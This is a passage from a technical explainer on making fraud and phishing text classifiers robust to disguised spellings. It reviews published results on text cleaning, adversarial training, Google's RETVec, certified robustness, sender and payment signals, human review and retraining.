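If "free" makes up one word in 2,000 and "prize" one in 50,000, multiplying these frequencies gives "free prize" a probability of one in 100 million. The software inserts a space because this is higher than the probability it assigns to the unknown word "freeprize". It can also split an unfamiliar surname or company name in the wrong place, so this repair suits messages better than name fields.

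### Results from phishing emails

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two levels of cleaning helped. Level 1 converted text to lowercase and deleted numbers, special characters and very common words. It also replaced links and addresses with standard labels and translated non-English emails into English. Level 2 also corrected spelling, with up to two edits per word, and separated words that had run together. Neither level included NFKC normalisation or a table of look-alike characters.

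The researchers trained separate models on text cleaned at Level 1 and at both levels. They then used four automated attacks to alter 498 phishing emails until the model classified them as legitimate. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters. The "Pruthi" attack imitates typing errors and changes at most one character per word. The version of TextBugger used here and an attack the researchers designed both include homoglyphs. After each attack, they cleaned the emails that had been misclassified and ran them through the model again.

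The table shows the results for a small neural network. Before this cleaning, the model missed all the emails counted here.

| Attack | Emails that fooled the Level 1 model | Caught after cleaning | Emails that fooled the Level 1 and 2 model | Caught after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 318 | 18% | 412 | 89% |
| Pruthi | 28 | 7% | 51 | 53% |
| TextBugger | 277 | 42% | 408 | 63% |
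| Researchers' own | 276 | 22% | 382 | 89% |

Level 1 may have made some alterations worse. It deletes digits, so "acc0unt" becomes "accunt", which still does not match "account". The spelling corrector in Level 2 can supply the missing letter. The word "prelly", which appears in one altered email, apparently in place of "reply", is harder to correct because "reply" and "pretty" are both two edits away.

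The percentages make Level 2 look better than it was, because all four attacks got more emails past the model that used it. A fairer comparison also counts the emails that each model caught without cleaning. For DeepWordBug, the Level 1 model caught 142 emails without cleaning and another 58 after it, a total of 200 out of 498 (40%). With both levels, the total was 389 out of 498 (78%). Detection also rises from 49% to 79% for the researchers' own attack, but it falls from 60% to 57% for TextBugger and from 87% to 83% for the Pruthi attack. These figures assume that cleaning would not have changed the verdict on the emails already caught, which Kulal and colleagues did not test.

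They also tested four other kinds of classifier, but some of those results are unreliable. The random forest has identical figures for DeepWordBug and the Pruthi attack, including the average number of queries, which suggests a copying error.

On emails that nobody had attacked, Level 2 raised the neural network's recall from 90.1% to 93.1% but lowered its precision from 83.4% to 77.2%. With 4,491 phishing and 22,458 legitimate emails, this means it caught about 136 more phishing emails and wrongly flagged about 435 more legitimate ones. The F1 score rose in nine of the 15 combinations of classifier and text representation and fell in the other six.

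The attacks were also designed against a classifier without cleaning, so the results measure only how well cleaning repairs that damage. A fraudster who could send test messages to the whole system would probably do better, because the verdicts would be based on cleaned text and they could keep the alterations that still worked.

### Earlier ways to repair or group words

An ordinary spelling corrector checks one word at a time. In 2019, Danish Pruthi and colleagues proposed a neural network that also uses the rest of the sentence. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, then predicts the intended word. "Payemnt" and "payment" have the same representation, so swapping the inner letters doesn't change the prediction.

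In one test, a BERT model judged whether film reviews were positive. Changing one well-chosen character reduced its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and correcting misspelled words before classification brought it back to 75%. The most accurate word repair did not always give the best protection. An attacker benefits if different misspellings of a word lead to many different repairs, because one of them may produce the classification the attacker wants. Replacing every unrecognised word with the same neutral word can be less accurate, but it leaves the attacker fewer options.

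*Robust Encodings*, published in 2020 by Erik Jones and colleagues, describes a method that groups words that could be mistaken for each other, instead of trying to recover the exact word. It replaces each word with a label for its group and trains the classifier on the labels. If all permitted misspellings of a word fall into the same group, none of them can change the classifier's result. If they fall into a few groups, the software can check every combination. The method can therefore guarantee that misspellings won't change the result, but only for the kinds of typing error that the developers planned for.

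Across six language tasks, BERT with these encodings kept an average accuracy of 71.3% against every combination of permitted typing errors, compared with 35.3% for a typo corrector against a simpler attack.

Grouping discards distinctions between words, and some of these matter in fraud. For example, deleting one letter from either "prize" or "price" gives "prie". A strict version of the method has to put both words in the same group, so the classifier can no longer distinguish them. Jones and colleagues also tested a looser grouping that keeps more words apart but is less stable. Neither of these studies used fraud messages.

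### Reading the message as a picture

Optical character recognition (OCR) makes many of the cleaning steps unnecessary. The software displays the message as an email program would, takes a picture and recognises the letters in it. Invisible characters and empty tags don't appear in the picture, and OCR will usually read a Cyrillic "a" in an English word as a Latin one. It can also read text inside images, which many of the French phishing emails used.

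OCR does not repair changes that the recipient can see, because "FREE", "pr1ze" and "p a y m e n t" look the same in an image of the message as in its text. OCR also makes its own mistakes, such as reading "rn" as "m", and its output depends on the font, the screen size and whether the program loads remote images. Microsoft uses OCR alongside other layers but has not published its OCR error rate or a comparison with Unicode cleaning.

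The main drawback of cleaning is the time it takes. If OCR took half a second per message, an invented figure, one million messages would need about 139 hours of processing. The character steps are much faster. The Unicode Consortium notes that most text is already in a standard form, so the software usually only has to confirm this. Spelling correction falls between the two. A seven-letter word has about 400 possible single edits and up to 160,000 double ones, although good software avoids trying them all. Kulal and colleagues chose their word-splitting tool partly for its speed, although an alternative was highly accurate. An operator could clean every message but use OCR only on those with images, unusual characters or borderline scores.

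### Keeping the original text

Cleaning removes evidence that somebody altered the message. If a screen keeps only the cleaned word "payment", it has no record that the word in the email contained a Cyrillic letter and a zero-width space. Cleaning can also make a screen miss a message it would otherwise have caught, as happened with one of Hummel and colleagues' spam messages.

The remedy is to store both the original and the cleaned text and record what each step changed. For the example, the record would list one tag inside a word, one invisible character, one full-width letter, one word in mixed alphabets and one repaired space. The classifier can take the cleaned text as input, with these counts as additional features. A reviewer can see both versions, and an investigator can later search the originals for the same pattern.

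Microsoft recommends treating tag characters outside flag emojis as a strong warning sign, because ordinary emails rarely contain them. But the precision of such a rule can change greatly from one month to the next. Before the campaign, most of the signature's hits were harmless, while during it, the campaign's finance-themed domains accounted for about 96% of the messages flagged.

The value of a warning sign depends on how much more often it occurs in fraud. Suppose 1% of messages are fraudulent, and an invisible character splits a word in 2% of frauds but only 0.01% of honest messages. Finding one multiplies the odds of fraud by 200:

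(1 / 99) × (0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 2.02,

which is a probability of 67%. That justifies a review but perhaps not an automatic block. If capitals occur in 30% of frauds and 20% of honest messages, they multiply the odds by only 1.5 and raise the probability from 1% to 1.5%. An operator can estimate these ratios from its own mail and should update them, because fraudsters change their methods and honest customers adopt new emojis.

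## Can the classifier itself be made robust, and what do other signals add?

Cleaning leaves some altered words unrepaired, so developers also try to build classifiers that can still classify these messages correctly. Training on altered messages helps a great deal against the kinds of change in those messages, but much less against others. A fraud screen can also use evidence that the sender cannot change by editing the text, such as account history.

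### Two ways to train on altered input

Adversarial training means training a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. The simplest way is to alter some training messages and keep their labels. In the logistic regression example, the weight of "pr1ze" stayed at zero because the word never occurred in training. If some fraudulent training messages contain "pr1ze", the same update rule gives it a positive weight. If developers alter only the fraudulent messages, the model may learn that any odd spelling means fraud.

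The other way is to alter the vectors that a neural network computes from the tokens. The fast gradient method shifts them by

*δ* = *ε* · *g* / ‖*g*‖₂, where *g* = ∇*ₑL*.

Here *e* stands for the token vectors and *L* for the model's loss, which measures its error. The gradient *g* points in the direction in which a small shift of the vectors increases the loss fastest. Dividing *g* by its length, ‖*g*‖₂, keeps only the direction, and *ε* sets the size of the shift. If the gradient had two components, 3 and 4, its length would be 5. With *ε* = 0.01, the method would shift the first component by 0.006 and the second by 0.008.

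The model then trains on the original and the shifted vectors together:

total loss = *L*(*e*) + *λL*(*e* + *δ*),

where *λ* sets how much the shifted version counts. The shifted vectors usually match no real word. This makes the method quick, since nobody has to search for a damaging spelling, but a small shift may not resemble what happens when a digit breaks "prize" into three tokens.

### Four versions of one phishing classifier

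In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (November 2025), Sajad compared the two methods by training four versions of an uncased DistilBERT model on a public collection of about 18,650 emails, 39% of them phishing. One version had ordinary training, two used one method each, and the fourth used both. For the character noise, Sajad altered about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training emails by deleting, inserting or replacing them, often with look-alikes such as "0" for "o".

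The table shows each version's accuracy, in per cent, as he added more noise to the test emails.

| Training | Clean text | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0 | 94.3 | 84.2 | 54.5 |
| Fast gradient method | 98.0 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 60.5 |
| Character noise | 97.9 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Both | 98.1 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

Neither character noise nor the fast gradient method measurably reduced accuracy on clean text, where the best and worst versions differed by about six of the 2,800 test emails. Character noise accounted for most of the improvement on noisy text. Adding the fast gradient method raised accuracy by another 1.6 points at the highest noise level, but Sajad used a single random seed, so a second training run might give a different gap.

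The ordinary model's accuracy of 54.5% is lower than the 61% that a program would score by labelling every email legitimate. Missing every phishing email would explain only 39 of the model's 45.5 points of error, so it must also have flagged at least a tenth of the legitimate emails. The study reports only accuracy, so it does not show how much of the loss came from missed phishing.

Noise of 20% is also very heavy. If it affects each character independently, a seven-letter word such as "payment" stays intact only 21% of the time, compared with 70% at 5% noise. The 5% level is closer to what a fraudster could use without making the email hard to read, and the combined training gained 3 points at that level.

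### Changes that were absent from training

Sajad altered the test emails with the same three operations he used in training, so most of his results show how well the models handle a familiar kind of change. The exception is the version trained only with the fast gradient method, which was trained without altered characters. It beat the ordinary model by 1.5, 3.6 and 6.0 points at the three noise levels. Some protection carried over to an unfamiliar kind of change, but training directly on altered characters gave far more.

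Sajad repeated the comparison on 39,154 emails from another collection. At 20% noise, accuracy was 95.7% with both methods and 67.6% with neither. He calls this a cross-domain test, but he split the second collection into its own training and test sets, so the result does not show how a model trained on one collection handles altered emails from another.

One of his examples suggests that the model trained with both methods had not really learnt to recognise altered words. He used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a classification. The word "account" counted towards phishing, with a score of +0.10. When he changed it to "acc0unt" and made a few other edits, the altered word counted slightly against phishing, at −0.08. The model still classified the email as phishing with 98% confidence because of other words, such as "your" and "unauthorized". A short message might not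 contain enough of these words to compensate.

The study did not test capitals or extra spaces, because Sajad converted all the text to lowercase and removed surplus spaces first. The character noise did not specifically include invisible characters or letters from other alphabets either.

Earlier research also found that adversarial training has narrow benefits. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) cite two studies from 2020 in which it typically worked well against the attack it targeted and less well against unseen ones. Lunghi and colleagues call it "a highly incomplete defense" and note that training against many attacks at once is cumbersome. The 2020 Enron experiment used identical letter replacements in its training and test emails, so its near-perfect recovery is about the best result one could expect. An operator can get a more realistic estimate by leaving one kind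 of change out of training and then testing the model on it.

### RETVec and Gmail

Google's RETVec (Resilient and Efficient Text Vectorizer) reads characters but gives the classifier only one vector per word, which avoids the long sequences of other character-level models. It writes each character's code point as 24 binary digits, so a word of up to 16 characters becomes 384 zeros and ones. A small neural network then compresses these into 256 numbers (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, *RETVec*, 2023).

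Many surface changes barely affect the binary code. An unaccented Latin letter and its capital differ in a single digit, so "FREE" and "free" differ in only 4 of the 384 positions. "prize" and "pr1ze" differ in 3, and replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic one changes 4. Inserting or deleting a character changes more of the code because it shifts every later character.

The small network learns to compensate for such shifts. Bursztein and colleagues trained it on 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages, plus random strings, and put typing errors into 80% of the training examples. The network learned to give similar vectors to two versions of the same word and dissimilar vectors to different words. It still had more trouble with deleted characters than with any other typing error.

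They then used three automated character attacks on a small BERT model that sorted news stories by topic. The attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time when the model used RETVec, 67.8% with byte-pair encoding and 71.3% with SentencePiece, another subword tokeniser. Most of the improvement seems to come from RETVec's binary code, because the rate was 45.6% even without the small network. Nearly half of the attacks still worked with RETVec, and the test did not involve fraud.

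In November 2023, Google (2023) announced that Gmail's spam classifier was using RETVec. According to Google, the change improved the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, by 83%.

The 38% figure more plausibly describes a drop in missed spam than a rise in the detection rate. A detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so it could rise by 38% only if Gmail had previously caught less than about 72% of spam. Bursztein and colleagues report that, with the false positive rate fixed at 0.80%, RETVec raised the share of spam caught by about 0.51%, which was 38% of the spam that the old version would have missed. If the 0.51% means percentage points, the share of missed spam fell from about 1.3% to 0.8%.

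Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reports that missed spam fell by nearly 18%, which does not match Google's figures. The figures may come from different tests, since a test with a fixed false positive rate could not have produced Google's 19.4% reduction in false positives. None of the figures separates altered emails from other spam, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from handling surface changes.

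Google no longer maintains the public version of RETVec, according to an April 2025 notice on an unofficial copy of the project's code page. The copy also lists the code as read-only since 13 October 2025, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists it as archived. The notice does not mention Gmail, and archiving the public code does not mean that Google stopped using its internal version.

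### Proofs that no small edit will work

Certified robustness goes further than testing. It is a proof that no edit within a stated limit changes the classifier's answer. For a classifier *f*, a message *x* and a limit of *r* edits, it guarantees that

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* within *r* edits of *x*.

An edit here means inserting, deleting or replacing one word.

Huang and colleagues obtain the proof by deleting words at random, a method that *RS-Del* (2023) introduced for sequences of any kind. The software makes many copies of a message, deletes about 90% of the words from each copy, classifies what remains and returns the most common result. A replaced word can affect only the copies that still contain it. If the software deletes each word with probability *p* and an attacker has replaced *r* words, an average share *p^r* of the copies will contain none of the replaced words.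 Those copies are identical to copies of the original message with the same words deleted.

In the worst case, every other copy switches from "fraud" to "honest". The fraud verdict survives if its lead over the other verdict satisfies

lead > 2(1 − *p^r*).

With *p* = 0.9, a guarantee against six replaced words requires a lead of 94 percentage points, such as 98% of copies against 2%. Seven would require 104 points, which is impossible. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit applies when the attacker also inserts and deletes words. The software estimates the lead from a sample of copies, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

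Huang and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of spam and legitimate emails averaging 228 words. The protected classifier was 97.81% accurate, compared with 98.02% for an ordinary RoBERTa model, and its median guarantee was six edits, the most that this deletion rate allows. When the DeepWordBug attack altered individual characters, the protected classifier was 94.3% accurate and the ordinary model 80.2%. This comparison may favour the protected classifier, because they counted an attack as failed if it took more than ten minutes, and a classifier that processes many copies of each email takes longer to attack.

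### Why six edits may not be enough

Writing "payment" as "p a y m e n t" takes seven edits, one to replace the word with "p" and six to insert the other letters as separate words. Spacing out this one word therefore exceeds the median guarantee. Inserting one invisible character into each of seven words also exceeds it, although the recipient would see no difference.

Counting characters instead of words does not solve this, because a sender can insert dozens of invisible characters into a short message and each one counts as an edit. The limit measures how much the stored text has changed, which is a poor guide to how much a reader notices. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits.

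Cleaning can cover part of this gap. If the software deletes invisible characters before classification, only the remaining changes count towards the limit.

Short texts get weaker guarantees. On news items averaging 38 words, the median guarantee covered two edits. For names, even a small guarantee can be harmful. "SIS DOO" and "SOS DOO" differ by one character, so a name screen that had to treat all strings within one character edit alike could not tell the two companies apart.

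Longer messages can have larger guarantees. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. A setting that deletes 90% of a 220-word email might delete 97.8% of a 1,000-word one, leaving about 22 words in each. Across four datasets, it raised the average guarantee by more than 50% and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by at most 2%.

The main drawback is computing time. Both studies classified 1,000 copies of each message to reach a verdict and another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee. An operator could calculate guarantees only during testing and use fewer copies in live screening. A guarantee also does not mean the verdict is correct. If the classifier labels a fraud "honest", the guarantee means only that nearby versions would get the same wrong label.

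### What a text change cannot alter

A surface change affects only the part of the score that comes from the text. In an invented example, a screen adds a text score and a score for all other signals to a starting value of −3, and flags anything with a total above zero. A fraudster disguises some words, which lowers the text score from 4.0 to 1.0.

| Message | Other signals | Total before | Total after | Result after the change |
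|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sender, link to a two-day-old website | +3.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Caught |
| Established sender, no link | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | Missed |

The same change to the text can let one message through and leave another blocked, because a screen may also use signals that the change doesn't affect. One is sender reputation, which is based on the past behaviour of an address, domain or computer. Editing the body of an email does not change that record. A fraudster can also disguise the visible words of a link, but the address behind them still has to lead to a working site. The screen can check how old that site is and whether anyone has reported it, much as Microsoft's filter used link reputation against a campaign that hid invisible characters in its emails.

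Payment screens have even more evidence of this kind. A transfer of £900 may be normal for one customer and very unusual for another, depending on the account's history. Lunghi and colleagues describe a study of bank fraud detection that identified only two features a fraudster could freely change, the time and the amount. The fraudster may not be able to see other features, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular card terminal.

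These conditions also make it harder for a fraudster to learn by trial and error. A payment that goes through may still lead investigators to block the card later, so the fraudster cannot be sure the attempt worked. The bank may also have updated its model before the next attempt. Lunghi and colleagues note that a fraudster with an unlimited supply of stolen cards could avoid most of these problems by using each card once, but stolen cards cost money.

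### When the text is the only early evidence

Other signals are weakest at the start of a fraud. A new marketplace seller has no sales history, and a new customer has made no payments. If the opening message of a "wrong number" scam comes from a new number, there is little to screen except the words.

A fraudster can also exploit someone else's good reputation, as the sender of the invisible-character emails did with ActiveCampaign's. An email from a hacked account comes from a real colleague's address. In these cases the other signals may lower the score, as they did for the established sender in the table, and a small change to the text can then determine the verdict.

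Because new accounts lack history, limiting their early activity may work better than treating every newcomer as suspicious, which would penalise honest customers. A marketplace could restrict how many messages a new account sends in its first week, and a bank could delay an unusually large first payment. These limits give reports and behavioural evidence time to accumulate before much money has moved. They do not help a sanctions screen at account opening, where the bank has to decide from a name and a few other details.

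### Human review

People can easily recognise "p a y m e n t", but they only see the messages that the screen sends them. Many operators choose these by score, which can miss fraud, as Sajad's examples show. His model gave a genuine sign-in alert a 59% probability of phishing and a real phishing email only 29%. If an operator sent everything between 40% and 60% for review, reviewers would see the harmless alert but not the phishing email. The phishing email contained no altered words, but a surface change can also lower a message's score.

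Operators can find some of these misses by checking a random sample of passed messages. If one passed message in 1,000 is a disguised fraud, a sample of 500 has a 39% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A sample of 3,000 raises the chance to 95%. Adding a few messages with mixed alphabets or invisible characters takes much less work and is more likely to find this kind of evasion. The review program has to mark these characters because they are hard or impossible to see.

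### Retraining as fraudsters adapt

The model can learn a new kind of change only after somebody has found examples, labelled them and retrained it. Labels can arrive weeks late if they depend on victims noticing a loss. Until then, the missed frauds may be labelled honest in the operator's data. Retraining on them too early would teach the model that "pr1ze" is a sign of honesty, because the update rule lowers a word's weight whenever it occurs in a message labelled honest. Operators can reduce this risk by leaving recent, unchecked messages out of the training data.

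Frequent retraining also makes poisoning easier. Lunghi and colleagues warn that it can give the newest data disproportionate influence, so a fraudster might need fewer planted examples.

Lunghi and colleagues point out that making a model more robust can reduce its ordinary accuracy, which means more false alarms or missed frauds every day, even if the threat it defends against seldom occurs. Sajad's clean-text results show no such loss, but they come from one model and one kind of noise. After each retraining, an operator should therefore repeat the paired tests on old and new surface changes and compare the new model's results on unaltered messages with the previous model's.
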